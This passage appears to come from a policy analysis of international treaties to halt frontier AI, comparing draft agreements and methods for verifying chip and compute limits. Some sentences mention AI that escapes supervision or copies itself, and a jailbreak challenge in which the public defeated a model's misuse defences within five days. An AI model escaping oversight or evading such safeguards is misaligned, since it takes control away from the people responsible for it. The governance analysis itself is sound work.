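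This is probably the hardest part of the draft to put into practice. It largely leaves officials to decide what counts as a useful application and what counts as a forbidden general method. In the United States, a ban on publishing could also conflict with freedom of speech. Under a 1946 law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it. The government used the law in 1979 to try to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law was constitutional.

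Scher and colleagues find the small number of people involved somewhat reassuring. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But a rival group could recruit from the 70,000 or so people who attend the leading AI conferences.

AI models can now do some of this work too. In August 2025, it wasn't obvious to Scher and colleagues that existing models could do much to advance superintelligence, so they focused on how companies train models rather than how people use them. They warned that once models could substantially automate AI research, an agreement would also have to control what people run on their chips, which is more intrusive. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, so a treaty signed now would probably need those controls.

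### Government by two countries

An executive council would run the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could act only when they agreed. A technical body led by a director-general would manage the details. In an emergency, the director-general could change the limits for up to 30 days without the council's approval.

Other countries could join the agreement and suggest amendments, but an amendment would take effect for everyone as soon as the council's members approved it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shared power more widely. It proposed a council with five permanent and ten elected members, which would make most decisions by majority vote, and a central agency to carry out inspections. The United States and China would probably prefer the newer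 arrangement, and other countries the earlier one.

It also lets each of the two powers stop the council from acting against it. The council must approve any short-notice inspection of a suspicious site and any declaration that a country has broken the rules. If the United States suspected a secret Chinese project, China could block both. The United States would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies, though it could still impose sanctions or, as a last resort, attack the site. Under the earlier version, a majority could have ordered the inspection over China's objection.

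### The costs its authors concede

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would deprive the world of the benefits of more capable general-purpose AI for as long as the halt lasted. They reply, correctly, that existing models and specialised systems would remain available. But these would make up for only part of the loss, since the world would still lack a general-purpose model that could have sped up many sciences at once.

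The United States would also have to give up its lead over China, but Scher and colleagues argue that racing to keep it is more dangerous. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1%, or who fears Chinese dominance more than a rogue AI, would have little reason to agree.

Inspections could leak commercial and military secrets. To reduce this risk, inspectors would be barred from taking data or storage devices away from a training site, and the most sensitive facilities would have fewer foreign visitors and more automated monitoring. But developers would still have to show officials their code and data, and hand over copies of partly trained models on request. If Wilkinson and colleagues are right that China cannot accept inspections that expose its companies' weights and training processes, these requirements would need to change.

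The most troubling drawback may be the potential for authoritarian abuse. A government that tracks chips, supervises training and interviews researchers could use those powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. They would also define the new powers narrowly and put them under international control. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the new powers would exist for all that time while protecting people from very little.

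They have the least to say about the costs to industry and investors, beyond arguing that a 10% chance of extinction would justify them.

### Reaching the full agreement in stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. They describe one possible path, which they call hypothetical.

1. The US and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Each country starts to track its own chips.
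2. Officials set up secure lines of communication, tell each other about their most important AI systems once a year, and give notice of major training runs.
3. The two countries negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on alignment, and governments prepare for the effects on jobs, security and the distribution of power.
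6. The world builds superintelligence, using what it has learned.

The early steps require little of governments and would be useful even if the later ones never happened. But the list has no dates, and nothing on it restricts training until the fourth stage. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that delay lets chips spread and makes secret facilities more likely. A government that believed their account of the danger might want at least a temporary limit on training during the talks.

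### Treaties that limit something else

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a much shorter treaty with the same 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling. It would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it. It is stricter than the MIRI draft in that it forbids states to possess or use models above the ceiling, as well as to train them. Taken literally, that would mean shutting down GPT-4 and everything larger. States would also have to regulate models above 10²¹ FLOP, a threshold that 16 H100s could reach in less than a day.

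Unlike the MIRI draft, Miotti's treaty doesn't restrict research. He expects algorithms to improve, so he wants states to meet at least once a year to lower the limits. The treaty would therefore leave the world exposed to any breakthrough made between meetings. It also leaves most enforcement to an agency that states would negotiate later.

**Red lines** prohibit specific abilities or uses and allow everything else. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Amodei's suggested ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be one. Such a rule would not affect most of the economy, and rivals can support it without trusting each other much.

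But a ban on biological weapons does nothing about loss of control. A ban on models that can copy themselves or escape supervision would be more relevant, but officials might not discover these abilities until after a company has trained the model. Anything dangerous that the negotiators failed to list would also remain legal.

**Licensing** lets frontier development continue under supervision. Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body certify countries instead of companies, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how countries oversee their airlines. Certified countries would not sell AI chips to uncertified countries or buy products made with those countries' AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" that would require developers above a compute threshold to pass audits of their models, security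 and management. A network of national safety institutes could pause development if the risk became unacceptable.

Licensing would probably catch careless companies. It would work less well if the whole field misunderstood the danger, because a developer could then meet every standard and still lose control of its model. The proposal by Trager and colleagues also covers only civilian AI, not military projects.

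**A joint project** would move the most advanced work into one international laboratory and prohibit it everywhere else. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis described such a laboratory in 2023 as a Multinational AGI Consortium. Having only one laboratory would remove the pressure to cut corners to beat a rival. But the laboratory could still lose control of what it built, and a thief or a hostile faction would need to penetrate only one organisation. Whoever controlled the laboratory would also have enormous power over everyone else.

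**Shared off-switches** would let each state halt the others' AI. Scher and colleagues mention several versions that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's largest clusters. Chips could stop working unless several governments regularly renewed their licences. Countries could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement. A larger group of states could let a minority, perhaps 30%, trigger a shutdown, so that a majority could not protect a dangerous project.

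Letting each side switch off the other's data centres would make a sudden breakout much harder, and would be far safer than bombing them. But it would not affect hidden chips. Governments might also be unwilling to let a rival control computers that their hospitals, banks and armed forces depend on. In a crisis over Taiwan, for example, either side might be tempted to use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The technology isn't ready either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure controls built into chips would take two to five years to develop.

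### How other treaties end

All these designs have to specify when the restrictions should stop. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in the main agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the ozone layer and the climate. None sets criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its goal. Their exit provisions mostly cover countries that want to leave early.

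The 1991 START treaty on nuclear missiles was to last 15 years and could be extended five years at a time. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ran until at least the end of 1936, and any party could end it with two years' notice, as Japan did. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under a clause allowing withdrawal if "extraordinary events" threatened a country's supreme interests. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other countries still dispute whether its withdrawal was valid. Countries can also break a treaty without leaving it. No country has left the Biological Weapons Convention, but Russia has admitted that it broke the rules.

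This gap matters more for AI than for biological weapons, because many people who support a limit on AI expect to want more powerful AI eventually, while hardly anyone wants biological weapons to become legal again.

### Candidate conditions for loosening the limits

Finke considers an agreement that caps training compute and raises the cap in several steps until it no longer restricts anyone. Each step has its own relaxation condition, an event or finding that triggers the increase. He judges possible conditions by four standards, in order of importance: whether they track the real danger, whether they leave states enough freedom, whether everyone can tell that they have been met, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully.

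| Condition | Tracks the danger | Leaves states free | Easy to verify | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the treaty | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
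| Conditions chosen later | Depends on the choice | High | Depends on the choice | Medium |

A treaty with no relaxation condition can still end if all its members agree. International law also allows a country to leave in rare cases when circumstances have changed fundamentally. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the agreement were about to overtake its members.

A fixed end date is simple, but the limit then expires whether or not AI has become safer. If companies expect it to lapse, they will spend the last year or two preparing for a burst of training. They will also know when to lobby governments against renewal.

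A record without serious incidents mostly shows that the permitted models were safe, and it provides little evidence about the more powerful models that the treaty had kept anyone from building. Someone who wanted the limits to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

Scher and colleagues list a global AI project among their conditions for lifting the halt. Finke points out that the project might never exist, because few governments would want to create such a powerful institution. If the treaty required a particular country to join the project, that country could keep the limits in force by refusing.

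"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI. It is the criterion that tracks the danger most closely, but somebody has to decide how much progress is enough. A council of experts could estimate how likely AI is to cause human extinction over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. Governments might not accept the answer, since they could weigh unemployment or war differently from the experts. Alternatively, the treaty could
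 set specific problems in advance, such as proving mathematically that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs.

A treaty that relaxed its limits once a model's defences against misuse passed a test could easily do so too soon. In one such test, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions, and none of them succeeded on all ten. The developer then opened a similar challenge to the public, and within five days several people had got through the whole set.

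### Finke's recommendation

Finke would have governments impose the limits now and choose the conditions for ending them later, because nobody can yet write a good condition. The Vienna Convention of 1985 is a partial precedent. Its members weren't ready to restrict the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so they agreed to study the problem, and binding limits followed in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke wants the AI limits in force during the study because AI is moving so quickly.

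His agreement would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the restrictions, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it expire.

Under Finke's plan, the limits expire unless the members agree to extend them, so the least worried government can end them by withholding its agreement. He suggests that a subset of the members could decide instead, which would reduce this problem. The MIRI draft has no end date, and either the United States or China can refuse to relax the limits, so the more worried of the two decides. That is safer if the danger is real, but if one government used its veto to hold back the other's economy, the other would have a strong reason to leave.

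### How much notice a country should give

Finke bases his withdrawal period on the time it takes to build a data centre. If a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a site for them, members need to be able to leave and resume their own work before it catches up. The fastest any developer has finished a frontier data centre is about four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. He therefore recommends four months' notice. In a study of 86 international agreements, about 28% had a notice period of four months or less.

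The calculation assumes the limit is high enough that exceeding it would require a frontier data centre. It wouldn't work for the MIRI draft, because 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, and a country could probably install that many in an existing building. The calculation also assumes the members cannot see the project coming or stop it. If they could, Finke would give them more time. If no outside country could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

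Notice also protects the countries that stay, and a longer period protects them better. Miotti's treaty requires six months' notice. The MIRI draft requires 12 months, during which the departing country must give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or permanently disable them. The country could still face sanctions or attack afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. A small country might comply, but the United States and China seem very unlikely to hand over their data centres after deciding that their supreme interests required them to leave. Between those two, the clause may serve mainly as an early warning.

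### Whether a pause only postpones the danger

The most common complaint about a long halt is that the danger will still be there when it ends. Chips and algorithms may have improved by then, so developers could make several years' progress in a few months. Safety researchers would have spent those years studying weaker models than the ones they need to understand. And over 20 or 30 years, governments change and agreements collapse, so the halt might end at a worse time than now.

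Some people who accept the danger therefore prefer a slow, supervised advance. They would let developers build the strongest models that humans can still control, and use those models to speed up alignment research. In their view, the MIRI draft bans some of the work that would allow the halt to end.

Scher and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the first part of the complaint. Their draft restricts research on algorithms and chips and allows the council to limit chip production, so less unused progress should build up. A compute cap alone would do much worse, because if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same amount of compute would achieve 243 times as much after five years. Raising the limit in small steps, as Finke suggests, would also make a sudden jump less likely.

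Their answer on safety research is weaker. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, and a research team could ask for permission to run a larger experiment, but either government could refuse. Scher and colleagues also argue that a model weak enough to trust may be unable to help solve alignment, while one strong enough to help may be too dangerous to build. If there is a range of ability in between that is both safe and useful, a total halt wastes an opportunity, but nobody has shown that this range exists or how wide it is.

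They do offer the beginnings of an exit plan. Governments might lift the halt once alignment researchers had solved problems reliably for years, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place. Supporters of the draft add that an international body will be better placed to set detailed conditions later, when it knows more. Finke's advice is much the same, but it includes a deadline for setting those conditions.

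Postponing a danger also has value because people live longer and can prepare. Whether it makes the eventual outcome safer depends on how they use the time and whether the agreement holds. Suppose that continuing today carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A pause that lasts until researchers are ready lowers this to 5%, while one that collapses into a hurried race raises it to 15%. If the chance of collapse is 30%, the overall risk with a pause is 8%, so the pause is worthwhile until the chance of collapse reaches 50%. If researchers learn nothing during the pause, even an orderly restart carries a 10% risk, and a 30% chance of collapse raises the overall risk to 11.5%.

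## Checking that states keep to a limit

A pause is more likely to collapse if governments can't verify that the others are keeping to it. To verify a limit on training compute, inspectors need to count the chips that factories make, find the chips already sold, confirm where they are and establish what they are being used for. If the agreement also restricts research, someone has to detect forbidden research too. A gap at one stage weakens the others, since inspectors can't monitor a chip they don't know about.

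| Task | Main methods | Readiness in late 2026 | Secrets at risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count new chips | Factory records and inspectors | Needs no new technology, but no international system exists | Sales, customers, chip designs | China would have to admit foreigners to its factories |
| Find chips already sold | Sales records, satellite images, informants | Works for large sites | Military and intelligence sites | Small or concealed sites |
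| Confirm locations | Visits, timed signals | Visits in use, signals at an early stage | Little from signals, more from visits | Covers only known chips |
| Establish use | Power and network data, devices in or beside chips | Rough methods now, secure ones years away | Model weights, code, customer data | Largely untested against a determined cheat |
| Detect research | Interviews, informants, code review | Human methods now, automated ones partly | Unpublished work, private messages | Needs few people and few chips |

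### Counting new chips

New chips are the easiest to count because few companies can make them. TSMC produces almost all the advanced ones, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory they need. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) propose that officials track every chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored site. They think this would be enough to keep new chips out of secret projects, because in the worst case governments could halt production at a handful of plants.

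In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates a chip registry as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. The politics look harder because, although the United States could probably get TSMC's records, counting China's output would mean sending foreign inspectors into SMIC, the main Chinese chipmaker. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether the technology would work, not how the United States and China would check on each other's officials.

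### Finding chips already sold

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It placed only 15% of the total in particular data centres, though that project covered only large and visible sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would identify the owners of many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If a government gathered one in twenty of that million, and each chip matched an H100, it could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two months.

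Inspectors can also look for the data centres themselves. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant, which stands out on a fairly small building. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program for finding data centres in satellite images. In his sample, it detected every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates with a simple calculation, which assumes that each chip achieves 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second.

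| H100-equivalents | Power | How visible the site is | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, unless someone hides it | 3 days | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Has cooling like a hospital's or a hotel's | 29 days | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 9.5 months | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

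A site with 1,000 chips could therefore exceed the limit in MIRI's draft treaty within a month, and satellites would probably miss it. Electricity records would not be enough to identify it either, because roughly 1,300 to 30,000 data centres draw that much power. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it actively tried. They admit that their 10,000-chip figure depends on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

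Some clues that a state is breaking the limit don't depend on the size of the building. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest asking suppliers of other specialised data centre equipment what they have sold and to whom. They also point out that informants and records of who has handled each chip could expose a project spread over many small sites.

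### Confirming where the chips are

Site visits to data centres are the oldest method and still one of the best. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews methods that the United States could introduce in about a year to enforce its export controls, and that might later serve an international agreement. It rates site visits as highly effective but expensive and intrusive.

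Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a company has declared 10,000 chips and secretly moved 5% of them elsewhere. If inspectors check 60 serial numbers at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing. If the company has moved only 1%, they need to check about 300 for the same chance. But no sample of declared chips will reveal chips the company never declared.

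People can also deceive inspectors during visits. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the men showed inspectors non-working replicas of servers that had already left, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test that the equipment runs and to check the identity of the people showing them around.

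A cheaper idea is to ask owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within a day or two. Data centres already replace failed chips (about 0.45% a year in one study), so the extra disruption would be small. Under a treaty, a neutral office would have to replace the embassy.

Timed signals could check chips' locations almost continuously. A trusted server sends a coded challenge to a chip, which answers using its own secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The top of that range is only about the price of 400 H100s. Ansari, citing the same 2024 study, gives less than $1 million over several years.

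This technology is starting to be used outside the laboratory. Researchers have built a basic prototype on H100s, and Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The closest thing to a large pilot so far began in November 2026, when Nvidia started requiring companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to prove where the chips are with its Fleet Intelligence software, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

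A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the idea "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, though Nvidia's new requirement makes his account more believable.

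Timed signals reveal little beyond a chip's rough position, which makes them attractive for a treaty. But they work only when a chip is installed and online, so they can't track one sitting in a warehouse. Someone who controlled the network or the servers could also falsify the results. China would have particular reason to worry about servers run by Nvidia. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security holes in a chip designed for the Chinese market.

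### Establishing what the chips are doing

A chip in a registered data centre might be training a new model or running an existing one (inference). An agreement that forbids large training runs but allows inference has to distinguish between the two.

Rough methods of checking already exist. Cloud companies know which chips each customer rents and for how long, and software can estimate the type of work from power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that one such program recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. If it wrongly flags legitimate jobs as often as it misses training, it would produce about 500 false alarms for every 10,000 legitimate jobs. Nobody has systematically tested how well such programs detect training that has been deliberately disguised.

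More secure methods would build the check into the chip. A counter inside a tamper-resistant casing could record how many operations the chip performs, or stop it at a limit. H100s already have counters, but these were designed for debugging and offer little protection against a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure versions and another four years to deploy them widely. If work began in January 2027, deployment would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035.

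Another approach is to make developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. To test whether a declared run happened as described, inspectors could then repeat a few segments of the training and see whether they got the same result. Researchers have yet to produce a version of this method that is both efficient and provably secure.

Other researchers are more optimistic. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Governments would install simple monitoring devices in data centres and build a jointly verified facility to check sensitive material without exposing it to either side. Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose six layers of checks, which use people, separate devices and features of the chips themselves, so that the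 system could still work if one layer failed.

The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes what it would take to be confident that chips supposedly limited to inference weren't doing much training. It would be enough to account for more than 95% of the chips' computation, or to wipe their memory every few minutes. The author knew of no prototype that met either standard.

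Until better tools exist, inspectors could rely on cruder ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that, with less than two years of preparation, two countries could jointly monitor everything that enters or leaves a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten add that inspectors could cut the power to any chips whose use they couldn't verify. That would be reliable, but owners would also lose legitimate uses of those chips.

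Secrecy is a bigger obstacle here than at the earlier stages. To repeat part of a training run, inspectors need some of the code, data and weights, and Chatham House's researchers doubt that China could accept this. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse, since more access gives more assurance but exposes more secrets. If a government withholds access, domestic opponents of the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand more. Better AI tools would also make it easier for inspectors to infer secrets from harmless-looking data.

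*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that inspectors have one advantage, which is that they need to catch a cheating state only once. But a check may also fail because of faulty hardware or software, so a cheating state can blame a malfunction. Governments would need to agree in advance how many unexplained failures justify a visit.

### Sixteen chips and better algorithms

MIRI's draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 16 would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft requires approval, and about five years to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling. MIRI's estimate of two years assumes lower precision and better utilisation. Few people would run a cluster for five years to train one model, which is some reason to think the limit is fairly safe.

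Better algorithms make a limit on compute less effective. The table shows how quickly this happens if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of 3 each year, or if the fall slows to a factor of 1.5.

| Years from now | Chips that match today's 16 if needs fall threefold a year | If needs fall by a factor of 1.5 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 |
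| 3 | Fewer than 1 | 5 |

Nvidia sells H100s in servers of eight, so at the faster rate a single ordinary server would exceed the safe size within a year. Inspectors who struggle to find 1,000 chips could not realistically expect to find every pair, which is why the draft restricts research.

The threefold estimate may be too high under a limit on chips. It comes from a period when companies had more computing power every year, and the limit itself might slow the improvement of algorithms. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites engineers who say that many ideas succeed in small experiments and fail in large ones, and a study which found that the benefits of several of the most important innovations depend on the scale of training. If researchers couldn't run large experiments, progress might fall to something like the slower rate, and the 16-chip limit would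 last more than twice as long. Nobody has established publicly how much AI research depends on compute, so this is a guess.

Other objections concern how intrusive enforcement would be, since enforcing a research ban would mean monitoring laptops, conversations and unpublished papers. Miotti's treaty avoids this monitoring by relying on compute limits that keep falling, but the table shows that it would soon have to cover very small clusters.

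### Detecting forbidden research

Scher, who also worked on the MIRI draft, considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with its own hidden data centres and good security. An established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might continue forbidden work under cover of permitted work. Academics or small groups might continue such work out of conviction, with few resources.

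He lists 28 methods and thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be most effective against secret projects. Governments could offer informants anonymity, money, and asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Officials could interview researchers regularly, perhaps with someone from the researcher's own government present. Intelligence agencies could look for unexplained chip rentals or hiring.

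The field is small enough for this to be plausible. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people in total are relevant to frontier research. He expects a legal ban to cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls that figure speculative.

He prefers automated checks for companies that have declared their work. An AI system could read all their code and report only suspected violations, which would protect their other secrets. Someone would still have to confirm that the system had seen everything and that nobody had tricked it. Inspectors could also work at the companies full time, as US nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978.

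Inspectors could also look for new methods in the training code used on large, monitored clusters. A secret group might invent a better algorithm on a few chips, but it couldn't use the algorithm on those clusters without showing it to inspectors. The group could still use it in a hidden data centre.

Scher acknowledges that research can require very little hardware. He cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Eight is half the size of the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored. He knows of no method that could reliably find every such cluster in the world.

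Automation could make detection even harder. A secret project currently needs skilled people, any of whom might reveal it. Once AI systems can do most of the research, such a project will mainly need chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher expects AI to be doing much of this work by the time any agreement takes effect. He is uncertain whether countries could verify a research ban, and warns that some of the verification methods would invite political repression without strong safeguards.

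### What arms inspectors could and could not count

Arms control has worked best where the forbidden objects are large. Under the 1991 START treaty, American and Russian inspectors counted missiles, launchers and heavy bombers. They could also choose a deployed missile and count its warheads under a cover that hid their design. From 1988 to 2009, at first under an earlier treaty, American monitors at the gates of Russia's Votkinsk missile factory checked vehicles big enough to carry a missile.

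The cover over the warheads in START inspections is an encouraging precedent, since it let inspectors verify the number of warheads without learning secret details about them. Counting chips in a sealed rack would be similar. But START did not limit warheads in storage, partly because neither side had a good way to count them. A chip is far smaller than a warhead, and inspectors can't tell what it is computing by looking at it.

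The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives inspectors much wider access. By 2023 they had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that its members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. This did not rule out undeclared weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals after joining in 2013, and inspectors confirmed their destruction. But international investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018.

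Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse. Scher points out that no member has ever used this right. Demanding an inspection implies a serious accusation, which a government may hesitate to make, especially if it would have to reveal how it got its information. An AI agreement could therefore grant strong inspection powers and still leave suspicious sites unvisited.

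The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and soon afterwards created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them on secret weapons work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. American officials suspected a violation, but Western governments did not learn the size of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected in 1989.

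This is probably the closest parallel to AI research, because the same laboratory can do permitted and forbidden work. It supports Scher's emphasis on informants, since a defector revealed what satellites had not. But the programme had been running for about 15 years by then, which is a reason for caution about relying on informants.

Inspectors can miss a secret programme even when they visit a country regularly. International nuclear inspectors failed to detect Iraq's weapons programme in the 1980s, which Avellar and Grunewald attribute partly to the inspectors' focus on individual facilities. The inspectors later began to assess everything they knew about a country's nuclear capabilities. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar combination for chips, with cheap remote checks first and visits when something looks wrong. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty would likewise let inspectors investigate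 events that remote sensors detected, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) notes that it is not on track to enter into force.

### Breakout time

Detection is useful only if it comes early enough for others to respond, so arms controllers pay close attention to breakout time. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

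For AI, the breakout time, meaning how long a state would need to train a dangerous model after it stops complying, depends mostly on how many chips the state has kept. Suppose a country has a million H100-equivalents running existing models in monitored data centres. If it expelled the inspectors and started training at 40% utilisation, it could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days, 10²⁷ in a month and 10²⁸ in nine and a half months. Preparing the data and reconnecting the chips would take more time, although the country might do some of that work beforehand. Nobody knows which of these runs, if any, would produce a dangerous model, so the breakout time could be anything from days to most of a year.

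An open breakout gives an immediate warning, but inspectors have to discover a secret one before the project ends. Suppose they have a 10% chance each month of finding a hidden site with 1,000 H100s. The site needs only 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so they would probably be too late. A 10²⁵ FLOP run would take nine and a half months, and their chance of finding the site before it finished would be about 63%. That is well above the 32% that removed the initial temptation to cheat in Gan's model, but it might not reassure a government that feared extinction.

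## Getting states to join and comply

An inspector who finds a hidden data centre can report it but can't close it. Other governments then have to decide how to respond, and a government thinking of cheating will try to predict what they will do. Negotiators can influence its decision by offering benefits to members and agreeing on penalties for those who cheat or stay out.

### Why each side doubts the other

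No outside authority can force a great power to comply with a treaty, and the International Court of Justice can only hear cases against states that accept its jurisdiction. A new leader may also not feel bound by a predecessor's promise.

China has good reasons to doubt US commitments. When Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. It has also reversed course on chip controls several times in two years. If the United States offered chips in return for limits on Chinese AI, China would have to wonder how long the deliveries would last.

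American doubts about China are just as reasonable. In 2015 Xi Jinping promised that China would not hack foreign companies to steal commercial secrets. The hacking seemed to decline for a while, but by 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. In a trade deal signed in January 2020, China agreed to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. The economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought none of the extra, although the pandemic may explain part of the shortfall.

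An agreement could still be worthwhile despite these records, but they are a reason to carry it out in small steps. If each side gives up a little at a time and checks the other before continuing, a broken promise does less harm.

### What a treaty could offer its members

Chips are the most obvious reward for joining. Under MIRI's draft treaty, only members could own large chip clusters or make AI chips. Officials would normally approve chip sales between members. A member could buy the machines that make chips only if the whole governing council agreed, because a country that joined, built its own chip factories and then left could supply itself for much longer than the few years that AI chips last. Countries outside the treaty could still rent monitored chips in member states over the internet, unless the members decided to cut that off too.

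The United States has already designed a bargain of this kind. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, the Biden administration's short-lived export rule of January 2025 offered other countries American chips in return for technology standards and protections. Companies never had to comply with the rule, so nobody knows how many governments would have accepted the offer.

Members could also get access to the best AI models. This is very valuable to a country whose banks and power companies need to find their security flaws before attackers do. So far, access has depended on the US government. On June 12, 2026, it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the government later lifted the restriction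 on Fable 5 but kept Mythos 5 limited to approved American users. A treaty that guaranteed access, and listed the few reasons for suspending it, would be a better offer than access at the US government's discretion.

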